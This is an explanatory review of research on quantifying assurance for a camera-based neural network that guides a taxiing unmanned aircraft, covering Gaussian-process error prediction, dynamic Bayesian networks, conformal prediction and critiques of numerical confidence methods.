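# Ewen Denney and Erfan Asaadi on quantifying assurance for machine-learning components in aircraft

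## Why put a number on confidence in an aircraft's neural network

In safety engineering, assurance means justified confidence that a system or component has the properties people rely on it to have. Engineers usually convey this confidence through a written argument, which a regulator accepts or rejects. Between 2019 and 2020, Erfan Asaadi, Ewen Denney and Ganesh Pai worked out how to state part of that confidence as a probability for aircraft that use machine-learned software. Their example was a neural network that uses camera images to help an unmanned aircraft taxi along a runway.

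Asaadi, Denney and Pai all worked as contractors at NASA's Ames Research Center in California. NASA's *New Tool for Developing Safety Assurance Cases* (2020) describes AdvoCATE, a program that Denney and Pai built because they had written safety documentation themselves and found it a lot of work. The two papers discussed here are *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components*, which the three presented in September 2019, and its successor, *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020). DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, funded both through its Assured Autonomy program. According to DARPA's *Assured Autonomy*, the program aims for "continual assurance", in which engineers assure a system provisionally at design time, then keep monitoring and updating that judgment while the system operates.

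### Assurance cases and learned software

An assurance case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is fit for its purpose in a stated environment. A safety case is an assurance case limited to safety. Both usually center on a structured argument, in which the author divides a broad claim, such as "this flight operation is acceptably safe", into narrower claims until each one rests on concrete evidence, such as a test report or a mathematical proof.

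Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, trace the safety case approach to a British committee of the 1970s, which observed that detailed safety rules encouraged compliance without thought and were often out of date soon after they took effect. Under this approach the operator has to find the hazards and justify the controls, so it can work where nobody has yet written a standard, as was the case for small unmanned aircraft. Clothier, Denney and Pai explained in *Making a Risk Informed Safety Case for Small Unmanned Aircraft System Operations* (2017) that regulators managed the risk from these aircraft mainly by restricting flights, and that an operator who wanted to go beyond the restrictions had to supply a comprehensive safety justification or a safety case. *Perspectives on Applying the Safety Case Approach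 for the Assurance of Complex Heterogeneous Systems* (2018), a talk abstract by the AdvoCATE developers, reports that the aviation regulator and NASA's own review boards examined and approved some of the developers' safety cases for real NASA flights.

A learned component is hard to assure this way for several reasons, some of which apply less to the taxiing example. One is that the software may keep learning in service, which barely applies to the taxiing network because its developers trained it beforehand and its parameters stay fixed in operation. Where software does keep learning, the difficulty is that present assurance methods, as DARPA points out, assume a system stops changing once it enters service. Later changes could invalidate an assurance case that a regulator has already accepted.

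Dataset shift, a difference between the data a model receives in use and the data it was trained on, is a more serious problem here. A network trained on images taken in clear midday light may be used in fog, and its errors can then affect the steering. The assurance case will contain assumptions about the environment, but nobody can use a written argument to check whether the current image resembles the training images while the aircraft is moving along the runway.

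Another reason to use a number is that onboard software can compare a probability with a threshold and stop the aircraft, but can do little with a chain of claims written in prose. Asaadi and colleagues therefore proposed in 2020 that people revise the written assurance argument at well-defined points between missions, and that the aircraft compute the numbers during missions.

This division is part of a longer project. In 2015 Denney and Pai, with Ibrahim Habli of the University of York, proposed dynamic safety cases in *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance*. These would continue the safety reasoning throughout a system's life, and measuring confidence numerically was one of their core principles. "Traditionally, a safety case is a static thing," Denney told NASA in 2020; he wanted a document that engineers update as they learn more about their hazards. But in a 2023 talk,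 *Dynamic Assurance Cases*, Denney, Menzies and Pai warned against frequent changes to the argument itself. They said that an argument which needs rewriting after operation was invalid to begin with. A probability is easier to update, because it can fall in fog and recover afterwards without any change to the argument.

### The taxiing aircraft

The example system has a camera on the wing, pointed toward the aircraft's nose. Each image measures 360 × 200 pixels in three color channels, which makes 216,000 numbers. These go into a deep convolutional neural network, a type suited to images, with about 100 layers and more than two million adjustable parameters. In the 2019 version, the output of interest is the cross-track error, which is the sideways distance from the runway centerline to the nose wheel, negative to the left and positive to the right. The 2020 version adds the heading error,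 which is the angle between the aircraft's heading and the runway's.

Everything downstream of the neural network is conventional. In the 2020 version, the network's estimates go to a proportional-integral-derivative controller, which produces the steering signals. This standard design corrects according to the present error, its accumulated past and its rate of change. Industrial partners supplied the system, and the published experiments used a commercial flight simulator. The simulator matters to the method because it records the aircraft's true position alongside each of the network's estimates.

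The network is in effect a software sensor, and Asaadi and colleagues treat it as one. This lets them ask the familiar question of how far its readings are from the truth. They call the network a learning-enabled component, meaning software whose behavior comes from machine learning, and they call the aircraft that contains it a learning-enabled system.

### From runway safety to sensor accuracy

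A *dependability attribute* is a general quality such as safety or reliability. An *assurance property* is a specific claim or quantity tied to an attribute, for example "the aircraft does not veer off the side of the runway". An *assurance measure* is a probability, or probability distribution, that expresses confidence in an assurance property.

For taxiing, the chain runs as follows.

| Applies to | Attribute | Assurance property | Assurance measure |
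|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Safety | It does not leave the side of the runway | Probability that its true offset stays below half the pavement width |
| Aircraft | Reliability | It stays within a set distance of the centerline (2 m in the 2020 paper) | Probability that its true offset stays below that distance |
| Network | Reliability | Its estimate of cross-track error is accurate | Probability distribution of the estimate's error |

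The step from the first row to the second is easy to defend, because the set distance is much smaller than half the runway's width and an aircraft that stays near the centerline is less likely to run off the edge. The step to the third row is harder to defend. A network can estimate the offset perfectly while the aircraft drifts out of bounds, because the controller also affects where the aircraft goes. Asaadi and colleagues acknowledge this in the 2020 paper. Their 2019 paper used a Gaussian process to model the network alone, and left open how to get from the network's error distribution to a probability for the aircraft. The 2020 paper uses a dynamic Bayesian network to model the whole system.

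Denney and Asaadi consider safety only at the level of the aircraft. They think it means little for a component in isolation, although a component's reliability can affect the aircraft's safety.

### Confidence computed from the argument

Denney and Pai had earlier tried a quite different way to quantify confidence. In *Towards Measurement of Confidence in Safety Cases* (2011), they and Habli turned a fragment of a real safety argument into a Bayesian network, a diagram of uncertain quantities with probabilities attached to the links between them. The claim was that an unmanned aircraft's autopilot correctly calculates the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. The evidence was wind-tunnel calibration of the air-data probe, the probe's datasheets, an expert review of the specification, and a formal proof that the code implements it.

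Each source of doubt became a node with five levels, from "very low" (0 to 0.2) to "very high" (0.8 to 1). An analyst gave each starting node a bell-shaped distribution cut off at 0 and 1. For the calibration the mean was 0.9, since the experiment had a 90% confidence level. The proof also got 0.9, but that figure came from the subjective judgment of the people who had developed the theorem prover. Confidence then moved upward by weighted averaging. With equal weights of 100, the mean confidence in the computation was

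(100 × confidence in the proof + 100 × confidence in the specification) / 200,

with a variance of 1/200, the inverse of the summed weights.

Denney, Pai and Habli meant the result to supplement the written argument. They said the main challenge was justifying and validating the model, and asked how anyone would defend the weights, the conditional probabilities or the assumption that certain nodes are independent.

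Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway, at NASA's Langley Research Center, later tested the method along with eleven others in a review whose journal version appeared in 2017. They rebuilt the 2011 network, using trial and error to find weights that closely reproduced its published results. Then they supposed that the air-data probe was known to fail too often, and changed one input, setting confidence in the probe's reliability to practically zero. The most probable rating for the overall claim fell only from "high" to "medium", with about 60% of the probability on "medium" and 34.5% still on "high".

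In the reconstruction, the probe carries a quarter of the total weight, the computation half, and the adequacy of the argument the remaining quarter. With confidence of roughly 0.8 in the computation, 0.5 in the argument's adequacy and zero in the probe, the average is still 0.525, even though the aircraft cannot do without the probe. Averaging treats a necessary part as if the other parts could make up for its loss, and no adjustment of the weights short of abandoning the average would fix that.

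Graydon and Holloway found implausible results in nine of the twelve methods. They also objected more broadly that most proposers had offered a worked example with a believable answer, and a single example cannot show that a method is trustworthy in general. Only two of the methods had been assessed empirically, one with 31 master's students and the other with a survey of 21 safety experts. Nobody had a reliable source for the expert probabilities and weights, and few proposers had said what level of confidence would justify putting a system into service. Graydon and Holloway also feared that people would trust a precise-looking figure more than an equally uncertain verdict in words. They argued that these uses of probability theory needed validation before anyone relied on them to approve a critical system, but they did not fault the theory itself.

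### Measured data in place of expert opinion

By 2019 Asaadi, Denney and Pai had changed the role of the argument. They still used it to break a broad claim into narrower ones, as in the chain from runway safety to sensor accuracy, but they now took the probabilities from a statistical model of the component or system, fitted to recorded data, rather than from the argument's structure. Their reason, given in the 2020 paper, is close to the critics' point about inputs. They say earlier methods relied on subjective data, which made repeatable, objective validation difficult.

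On that point the new method is a clear improvement. The simulator supplies the true cross-track error, so the error of each estimate can be measured, and anyone with the same data can check the model's predictions against it. The method still depends on judgment, because the authors chose the form of the models and used their knowledge of the system to decide which variables influence which. The 2020 paper also has an explicit decision rule, as Graydon and Holloway wanted, but its threshold is based on the industrial partners' engineering judgment.

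The new method also avoids the failing-probe problem, but only because its number now covers one property instead of a whole argument, so there are no branches to average. A high probability of staying near the centerline gives no information about obstacles on the runway, which the 2020 paper explicitly leaves aside, or about whether the simulator resembles a real airport. A regulator deciding whether to approve the aircraft would still have to read the whole case and judge it. The new method does little to help with that decision, which is the one Graydon and Holloway had in mind.

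Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, distinguish probabilities that form part of a claim ("this device fails on demand less than once in a thousand times") from an assessor's confidence that a claim is true. The 2011 method was meant to quantify the assessor's confidence. Asaadi, Denney and Pai describe the taxiing probabilities as confidence, but these look much more like part of a claim, because they are about where the aircraft is or will be and hold if the model is right.

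Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby still pursue the second kind. They criticize the 2011 network because it copies the argument's structure and so leaves out dependencies between claims at the same level, which are the main reason to use a Bayesian network. They have also dropped their own older calculation, which multiplied the confidence in each supporting claim. Five claims at 95% gave about 77%, and adding more levels to an argument lowered the figure further, largely regardless of the argument's content. In their new method, assessors first decide whether the argument is logically sound and only then calculate. A claim that the probe is reliable, when it plainly is not, would fail at the first stage. This seems a fair reply to the counterexamples, but it relies on people to catch the serious faults before they calculate anything. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that the numbers are supplementary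 and subjective.

In *Confidence in dynamic assurance cases*, Diemert (2026) still counts subjectivity and precision among the problems of numerical methods, and adds that they cannot account for assurance cases that change with live data. The paper offers an alternative called Certus, in which assessors use deliberately vague phrases such as "very high belief" and make them depend on current evidence. The taxiing probabilities do respond to live data, so that criticism fits the argument-based methods better.

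What remains is doubt about the model that produces the probability, and this can matter more than the probability itself. Bloomfield and Rushby give a simple formula for it:

R = P × R₁ + (1 − P) × R₀

Here P is the confidence that the assurance argument is correct, R₁ is the risk if it is, and R₀ is the risk one would assume without it. Suppose, for illustration, that the modeled chance of leaving the safe zone is 1%, that an assessor is 95% sure of the argument behind the model, and that the assessor would put the chance at 20% without that argument. The overall risk is then 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.20, or 1.95%. About half of that comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. More taxiing data from the same simulator could make the 1% estimate more precise, but it would do little to raise the assessor's 95% confidence if the main worry is that the simulator differs from the runway.

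## Confidence in the network alone: predicting its error

On a real runway, unlike in the simulator, the aircraft's true position may not be available to check the network's estimates against. In 2019 Asaadi and colleagues therefore built a second model that predicts from a new camera image how large the network's error is likely to be.

Denney and Asaadi started from four qualities that engineers want in any distance sensor. Accuracy is how close the estimates come to the true value. Precision is how much repeated readings of the same thing vary. It has no useful meaning here because the trained network always returns the same number for the same image. Stability is how much the error drifts over a sequence of images, such as those from a taxi run, and robustness is how much the estimates vary when the inputs are abnormal. Stability and robustness would both matter on a runway, but the paper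 leaves them out for lack of space and quantifies only accuracy.

Asaadi and colleagues wanted a distribution of the network's error for each camera image, so they used a Gaussian process. This statistical model predicts an unknown function, here the network's error, and gives a normal distribution rather than a single value at each input. Fitting one distribution to all the known errors would have been simpler, but the result would be the same for every image, in sunshine or in fog.

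### From known errors to a predicted error

The method assumes that similar images lead to similar errors, so Asaadi and colleagues needed a way to measure similarity. Each image has too many pixel values to compare directly, so they used the values in the network's first fully connected layer, which comes after the convolutional layers and holds a condensed description of the image. They shortened this description further with principal components analysis, which keeps the few combinations of features that vary most. They then clustered similar images and sampled from the clusters, so that a small set would still reflect the variety of the whole. Finally, they computed the network's error on each sample and fitted the Gaussian process to the results.

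A covariance function turns distance into similarity. The paper uses the squared exponential:

k(a, b) = s² exp(−d² / 2ℓ²)

Here d is the distance between two images' shortened descriptions, s² is the variance of the error before any data come in, and ℓ sets how quickly the similarity fades with distance. Let X be the sampled inputs, E their known errors and X′ a new input. K(A, B) is the table of covariances between the inputs in A and those in B. The predicted error at X′ then has a normal distribution with

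mean = K(X′,X) K(X,X)⁻¹ E

covariance = K(X′,X′) − K(X′,X) K(X,X)⁻¹ K(X,X′)

The mean is a weighted sum of the known errors. The covariance is the uncertainty before any data minus the part the samples account for. This is the standard result in Rasmussen and Williams's *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning*. The preprint of the 2019 paper omits the factor K(X′,X) from the covariance. That must be a slip, because with 600 samples and one new image, the printed formula would subtract a column of 600 numbers from a single number.

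As an invented example, suppose there is only one sample, with a known error of 0.5 m, and the variance before any data is 1. A new image has a correlation of 0.9 with the sample. Its predicted error has mean 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 m and variance 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, so the probability that the error is under 1 m in either direction is about 0.90. For an image with a correlation of only 0.1, the mean is 0.05 m, the variance is 0.99 and the probability is about 0.68.

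That 0.68 is almost exactly what the model would give with no data. For a very unfamiliar image, the predicted mean error returns to zero, as if the network were right on average, and only the larger variance lowers the probability. How far the probability falls depends on s². If the variance before any data were 0.25 instead of 1, the same image would get a probability of about 0.95. A low probability in fog is therefore reasonable as a warning, but it isn't a measured success rate.

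Asaadi and colleagues had no accuracy requirement for the taxiing network, such as the 1 m limit in this example, so they reported the predicted distributions.

### The simulator experiment

The experiment used one of the simulator's airports, where the centerlines were partly obscured. Asaadi and colleagues collected images while a software controller or a person with a joystick taxied the aircraft. They trained the network only on images taken at noon in clear weather. Then they ran it on 5,600 images taken at noon in clear and overcast weather, and used 600 of these to fit the Gaussian process. They tested on more images from these two conditions and from two that were new to the Gaussian process, fog at noon and clear weather at 6 pm.

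In the familiar conditions, 68% of the network's actual errors fell within one standard deviation of the predicted mean and 91% within two. A normal distribution would give 68% and 95%. The authors call the model reasonably accurate in its training environment, which seems fair for typical errors. But errors beyond two standard deviations, which matter most for safety, were nearly twice as common as predicted (9% rather than about 5%).

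Even these figures may be too optimistic, because the test images came from the same airport and the same conditions as the 600 samples. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) worked on detecting runways from landing aircraft. They put all images of a given runway in either the training set or the validation set, because images of one runway are so alike that a random split would leak information from one set to the other. The 2019 experiment has no comparable test on a second airport.

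The predicted standard deviations in fog and at 6 pm differed noticeably from those in familiar conditions, and uncertainty was higher. Asaadi and colleagues read this as a sign of dataset shift and concluded that neither the network nor the Gaussian process could be trusted in those conditions. They had the true positions for these images too, but did not report what share of errors fell within the predicted ranges. The experiment therefore shows that the predicted uncertainty responds to new conditions, but not how much worse the network performed in them.

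In one run of about 1,200 images, made in clear weather at noon under a software controller, the Gaussian process was very uncertain for roughly the first 350 images, and some of the actual errors still fell outside its two-standard-deviation range. After that its predictions were accurate. The authors set a threshold for abnormal uncertainty at two standard deviations in the distribution of uncertainties they had seen in familiar conditions, and the uncertainty early in the run exceeded it. They hypothesize that the 600 samples did not represent that part of the training environment well enough.

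If they are right, the alarm came from a gap in the Gaussian process's data, in conditions the network was trained for, and not from the weather or the light. An aircraft that stopped on this signal would have lost more than a quarter of the run. That might be acceptable for a conservative monitor, but the remedy would be to choose better samples for the Gaussian process, not to change the network.

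### Unfamiliarity, error and coverage

The covariance formula does not contain E. The known errors may help to set s² and ℓ, but after that the uncertainty depends only on where the new image lies relative to the samples. If the network's errors were large in a well-sampled region and small in a sparse one, the Gaussian process would still assign a lower variance to the well-sampled region. The variance mostly measures how unfamiliar an image is, which is related to the network's error but does not always match it.

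The features borrowed from the network add to this problem. Asaadi and colleagues note that very different images may produce similar features, and that principal components analysis may discard features with a large effect. In the first case, the Gaussian process would predict similar errors for two unlike scenes with high confidence. A fault in how the network processes images can therefore also prevent the Gaussian process from detecting the resulting error.

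Dario and colleagues separate three questions that monitors often combine: whether the aircraft is within its specified operating conditions, whether the image resembles the training data, and whether the network is interpreting the image correctly. They argue that a monitor which uses the network's internal features cannot distinguish an unfamiliar image from a misinterpreted one. By that argument, the 2019 monitor does not detect dataset shift alone, although it was proposed for that purpose. Dario and colleagues' own detector for unfamiliar images works before the network runs. It measures brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges, and flags an image if any of the four is extreme compared with the training set. This method is crude and would miss a strange object on a normally lit runway, but flaws in the network cannot affect its results.

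The 2019 paper also has no separate metric for coverage, meaning how much of the range of conditions the aircraft may meet is present in the data. It reflects coverage only through uncertainty that rises on unfamiliar inputs, so an engineer learns of a gap when the aircraft encounters it. Dario and colleagues checked their data against a written specification, which an engineer can do before the aircraft moves. They defined the distances and angles of a normal landing approach and found that only 7,868 of 12,212 training images, about 64%, fell within them. This percentage does not measure how much of the specified range the images cover.

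The method also assumes that the errors follow a multivariate normal distribution, which seems somewhat inaccurate in the tails, given the 91% figure. The standard calculation requires inverting the matrix K(X,X), and the computation this takes grows with the cube of the number of samples, so ten times as many samples would take about a thousand times the computation. Asaadi and colleagues mention sparse Gaussian processes, which approximate the full calculation, as a possible way to reduce the computation.

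### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction does not assume that errors follow a normal distribution or any other particular distribution. It sets the margin around each prediction using calibration data, which are labeled examples that the network did not train on. In an invented taxiing example, the network's 90th smallest absolute error on 99 calibration images is 0.6 m, so the monitor reports the network's estimate plus or minus 0.6 m. If a new image comes from the same distribution as the calibration images, this range contains the true offset with a probability of at least 90%.

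A group at Vanderbilt University developed this idea for monitoring learned components. Boursinos and Koutsoukos (2021), in *Assurance Monitoring of Learning Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems Using Inductive Conformal Prediction*, monitored classifiers, which choose a label instead of estimating a distance. They trained a network to place inputs of the same class close together, and used the distances to score how badly each possible label fits a new input. The monitor keeps a label if the share of calibration examples that fit as badly or worse is above a chosen error rate ε. If one label remains, the system uses it. If several remain, the monitor raises an alarm. If none remains, the input may be unlike anything in the data. In tests on a wall-following robot, speaker recognition and traffic signs, the error rates matched the chosen levels and there were few alarms.

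The guarantee is an average over many inputs, so it does not give a 90% probability for any particular image. In the simple taxiing version, the range stays at 0.6 m however foggy it gets. The Gaussian process adapts to the image, but its probabilities are only as good as its assumptions. The two methods would combine well. One could divide each calibration error by the standard deviation that the Gaussian process predicts, then find the multiple that covers 95% of these ratios. Judging by the 2019 results, that multiple would be somewhat more than two. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) suggests hybrids of this kind.

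In their own experiment, they tested the basic method by enlarging the boxes that two detectors drew around runways, aiming to enclose the whole runway at least 70% of the time. The enlarged boxes did so 74% to 77% of the time and were 11% to 16% bigger in linear size. A 70% target is far too low for an aircraft, and a higher one would need bigger boxes.

Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, examined the drawbacks of this caution in a taxiing task. They simulated a small wheeled robot in place of the aircraft and divided its cross-track and heading errors into 15 combined states. The network output a set of possible states, and the controller could take only actions acceptable in all of them. This generally made the robot less likely to leave the taxiway or turn too far. At a confidence level of 95%, it also completed more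 runs than a version without conformal prediction. At 99% and above, the sets grew, and the robot often had no permitted action left. Scarbro and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee strictly did not apply to the controlled robot, because the calibration data came from a robot that chose its actions at random.

Weather and light are a bigger threat to that guarantee, since fog breaks the assumption that new images resemble the calibration images. Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, studied eight supply-chain prediction tasks disrupted by COVID-19. The share of prediction sets containing the right answer fell by 0.1 percentage points in one task and by 77 in another. Standard detectors picked up a shift in all eight, but their readings had almost no relation to the size of the drop. The study used tables of business data and a different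 type of model, so its numbers do not transfer to runway images. Still, the result is a reason not to treat the 2019 paper's rising uncertainty as a measure of how badly the network is doing.

One correction for shift, described in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026), recovered some of the lost reliability on standard image-classification datasets but made the prediction sets larger. Larger sets would probably make a taxiing aircraft stop more often.

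### Weighting errors by expected use

A regulator may care less about the current image than about how often the network will fail over a year of flying. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, estimate that rate for classifiers. They divide the possible inputs into small cells, estimate the probability of a wrong label in each, and weight it by how often the system will meet inputs from that cell:

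λ = Σ Opᵢ λᵢ

Here λᵢ is the error rate in cell i, Opᵢ is the probability that the next input falls in that cell, and λ is the overall probability of a misclassification.

Weighting the cells can change the average error rate considerably. In a two-dimensional test problem with 62,500 cells, the plain average of the cell error rates was 0.30%, while the weighted average was 0.49%, because the classifier made most of its mistakes near the boundary between the classes, where inputs were especially common.

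An invented taxiing case works the same way. Suppose 70% of images come from clear weather, 25% from overcast and 5% from fog, and that the network is more than 1 m off in 1% of the clear images, 3% of the overcast ones and 30% of the foggy ones. The overall rate is 0.7% + 0.75% + 1.5%, or 2.95%, and fog accounts for about half of it. At an airport with twice as much fog and correspondingly less clear weather, the same network's rate would be 4.4%. Unlike the Gaussian process, this method makes coverage explicit, because someone has to state how common each condition is and find an error rate for it.

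Those numbers are hard to get. Dong and colleagues assume that their dataset reflects real use, but concede that this may fail because developers usually collect training data in a balanced way. They also assume that successive inputs are independent, which consecutive frames from a taxiing aircraft plainly are not. Images have far too many cells to examine, so they compress the images and test a sample. Their method also relies on all inputs in a small cell sharing one correct label. Cross-track error is continuous, so the taxiing network would need either a version of the method that handles distances or a fixed error limit for classing each estimate as right or wrong.

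Any such limit would also have to depend on where the aircraft is. A 1 m error does little harm when the aircraft is on the centerline, but it is much more serious when the aircraft is 1.8 m to one side and the network reports 0.8 m. In 2020 Asaadi and colleagues therefore chose to predict the aircraft's true offset.

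## Confidence in the whole system: the probability of staying near the centerline

An accurate network does not guarantee a safe taxi run, partly because the timing of its errors matters as well as their size. Suppose every estimate is off by 0.5 m in the same direction. The controller will steer until the estimate is zero and then hold the aircraft half a meter from the centerline. If the errors instead alternate between left and right, their average size is the same, but they will mostly cancel out because an aircraft cannot change course several times a second.

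Taxiing networks make errors that persist. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) describes tests in which a network mistook a marking along the side of the runway for the centerline. When the researchers covered the marking with a patch the color of the runway, the aircraft completed its run. At night the marking was too dark to cause this mistake, but the aircraft left the runway from at least one starting position where it taxied correctly in the morning. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) reports that a network called TaxiNet worked well in the late morning but consistently failed to track the centerline in the early morning. In the afternoon its performance fluctuated as a shadow moved across the image. Averaging the error over many images would hide most of these problems.

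### The claim and the variables

The assurance measure in the 2020 paper is the probability that the aircraft's true cross-track error is less than 2 m on either side, now or in the next two seconds. The industrial partners got the performance objectives from professional pilots.

Asaadi, Denney and Pai used a dynamic Bayesian network to infer the true cross-track error during a run. Such a network is a probability model of variables that influence one another from one time step to the next. Theirs has five main variables.

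| Variable | Meaning | Source during taxiing |
|---|---|---|
| True cross-track error | The aircraft's real offset, as one of nine intervals | Inferred |
| Estimated cross-track error | The neural network's estimate of the offset | Observed |
| Estimated heading error | The neural network's estimate of the angle to the runway | Observed |
| Image | The current camera image | Observed |
| Outlier flag | Whether the image appears to come from unfamiliar data | A separate monitor |

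Seven of the nine intervals, or states, lie within 2 m of the centerline. The other two cover everything beyond the limit, one on the left and one on the right. If p₁ to p₉ are the probabilities of the states from left to right, then

P(true offset < 2 m) = p₂ + p₃ + p₄ + p₅ + p₆ + p₇ + p₈

and the probability of a violation is p₁ + p₉.

The paper also reports the probability for a narrower limit of 1.43 m, which the industrial partners wanted when they integrated the measure into the aircraft. This figure probably comes from dividing a 4 m band into seven equal intervals of about 0.57 m and removing the outermost one on each side, which leaves 1.43 m on either side of the centerline.

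### From one time step to the next

In a model of this kind, the probabilities at one step become the starting point for the next. The standard update has two parts, a prediction from the previous position and a correction from the new observations:

new probability of state i ∝ (fit of the observations with i) × Σⱼ P(i | j) × (old probability of j)

Here P(i | j) is the chance of moving from state j to state i in one step, and ∝ means that the nine results still need rescaling to add up to 1.

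In an invented example, the aircraft is drifting to the right. The model assigns a 90% probability to the aircraft being in the last slice inside the right-hand limit and 10% to its being one slice further in. The chance of crossing the limit in one step is 40% from the last slice and zero from the other, so the predicted probability of a violation is 0.9 × 0.4, or 36%. The next image is three times as likely from a position inside the limit as from one outside. The weights become 0.36 for outside and 0.64 × 3 = 1.92 for inside, so the probability of a violation falls to about 16%.

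Heading matters because it affects where the aircraft will be next. At 5 m/s with a heading error of 10°, an aircraft moves sideways by about 0.29 m in a third of a second, so one that is well inside the limit may soon be outside it.

The software forecasts by repeating the prediction without the correction, because it has no future images. Asaadi and his co-authors used six steps of 0.33 s each. They based this on how long the aircraft would take to leave the side of the runway after crossing the 2 m limit, given the runway's dimensions and the maximum taxiing speed. Uncertainty should grow with each step, which they consider desirable.

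A Kalman filter, the usual tool for estimating a position from noisy sensors, is a special case of a dynamic Bayesian network. It assumes normally distributed sensor errors that average zero, with the same uncertainty for every reading. Neither assumption suits a camera in changing light. The 2020 model instead uses discrete probability distributions that can take any shape and differ from image to image.

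Those image-dependent probabilities come from an ensemble of 280 decision trees, which replaced the Gaussian process that Asaadi and colleagues had used in 2019 to predict the network's error. A decision tree puts an example through a series of yes-or-no tests until it reaches a group of similar training examples. If 60 of the 100 examples in that group came from one position state, the tree gives that state a probability of 60%, and the ensemble combines the probabilities from all its trees. Trees handle large datasets much more easily than a standard Gaussian process does. They can also split the probability between separate positions, such as near the centerline and far to the right, which a single normal distribution cannot do.

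Scarbro and colleagues obtained position probabilities more directly, by having the perception network output a probability for each of five lateral states. This is simpler, but each estimate is based on a single image and doesn't take into account where the robot was a moment earlier.

### How well the model detected violations

In the paper's example scenario, the model assigned a probability of about 95% to the aircraft being within 2 m of the centerline. The state it rated most probable contained the true position, even though the neural network's own estimate was inaccurate. The authors also tested the model on simulated taxi runs in environments that were not used to develop either the network or the model.

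They built the model from about 37,000 images and tested it with two versions of the neural network. One was trained on clear and overcast afternoons, the other on clear mornings and clear afternoons. For comparison, they also counted a position as a violation if the network's own estimate was 2 m or more.

In this test a "positive" is a safe position. Sensitivity is therefore the share of truly safe positions that the method accepts, and specificity is the share of true violations that it detects.

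| Network's training conditions | Test conditions | Network's estimate: sensitivity / specificity | Model: sensitivity / specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and overcast afternoons | Clear, 7:30 am | 0.85 / 0.95 | 1 / 1 |
| Clear and overcast afternoons | Clear, 10:15 am | 0.83 / 0.87 | 1 / 1 |
| Clear and overcast afternoons | Overcast, 7:30 am | 0.87 / 0.85 | 1 / 1 |
| Clear mornings and afternoons | Overcast, 12:15 pm | 1 / 0.01 | 0.80 / 0.99 |
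| Clear mornings and afternoons | Clear, 11:45 am | 1 / 0.20 | 0.98 / 0.80 |

For a sixth test, with the second network in clear weather at 7:30 am, the paper marks two entries as not applicable.

The overcast test at 12:15 pm shows the largest difference. The network's own estimate identified only 1% of true violations. It accepted every safe position, but a rule that called every position safe would do the same. The model identified 99% of the violations but rejected a fifth of the safe positions. The authors suspect that the network's estimates were biased in these conditions.

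This is a real improvement, though the network's estimate is a weak baseline. An engineer who distrusted the estimates could set a stricter limit than 2 m and catch more violations without a second model. Comparing the two across a range of limits would show how much of the gain comes from the dynamic Bayesian network. The gain at 12:15 pm would probably remain in such a comparison, because a network that misses 99% of violations gives very little information about them.

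The clear test at 11:45 am is more worrying, because the model missed one violation in five under conditions that, as described, are close to those in which the second network was trained. The perfect scores in the mornings are encouraging, but the table does not give the number of violations. Even if the model had caught all of 100 independent violations, a true miss rate of up to 3% would remain plausible, and successive images from one run are far from independent.

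How often a warning is correct depends on how common violations are. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 images in a run show true violations, and the model performs as it did at 12:15 pm. It would flag about 50 true violations and 190 safe positions, so roughly four in five warnings would be false.

The table also cannot confirm the 95% figure, because its measures depend only on which side of a threshold the probability falls, not on whether the probability is right. A model that gave a 35% chance of violation whenever the aircraft was outside the limit, and 5% whenever it was inside, would score perfectly on both measures. To test the probability itself, someone would have to collect the cases where the model gave a probability of 95% and count how often the aircraft was within 2 m. The forecasts need the same check at each of the six steps.

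### The 0.3 threshold

The authors consider the claim of assured taxiing to have failed when the probability of a violation reaches 0.3. They chose this threshold by judgment, to balance the risk of running off the runway against the risk of stopping too often.

Whether the threshold is reasonable depends on how much worse a missed violation is than a false warning. If it is C times as bad, warning is worthwhile when the probability p of a violation satisfies pC ≥ 1 − p. A threshold of 0.3 corresponds to C = 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. That seems low if a missed violation means an accident. It is easier to defend here, because an aircraft 2 m from the centerline is still on the runway and the software will check again a third of a second later.

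A more serious problem arises with unfamiliar images. According to the paper, these yield a uniform distribution, in which all nine states are equally probable. Two of the nine lie outside the limit, so the probability of a violation is 2/9, or about 0.22. Because this is below 0.3, the system would still count the taxiing as assured even though its estimate gave no information about the aircraft's position.

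This is an inference from the paper's figures, not a failure that the authors observed. Other parts of the model, such as the previous position, may move the final probability away from 2/9, and the software could treat the outlier flag itself as a reason for caution. But on the arithmetic alone, a worse view can even remove a warning. Suppose the model puts the chance of a violation at 35%, too high for the claim to hold, and then the view deteriorates so that the model's answer moves halfway toward the uniform distribution. The chance of a violation becomes 0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.22, or about 29%, and the claim holds again.

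The result also depends on how the designers divided the runway. If they had put two states beyond the limit on each side instead of one, a uniform distribution over the eleven states would put 4/11, about 0.36, outside the limit, and the claim would fail for the same aircraft and image. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 would fix the nine-state case but cause more stops, so a separate rule for unfamiliar images seems better.

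### Checking one learned model with another

The checker is also a learned model, and its data came from the same environments as the network's. The images were different, and the authors did not have the network's training data. But if those environments don't include snow or wet pavement, neither model will have been trained on those conditions. The two also share a camera, so a dirty lens may cause errors in both at once.

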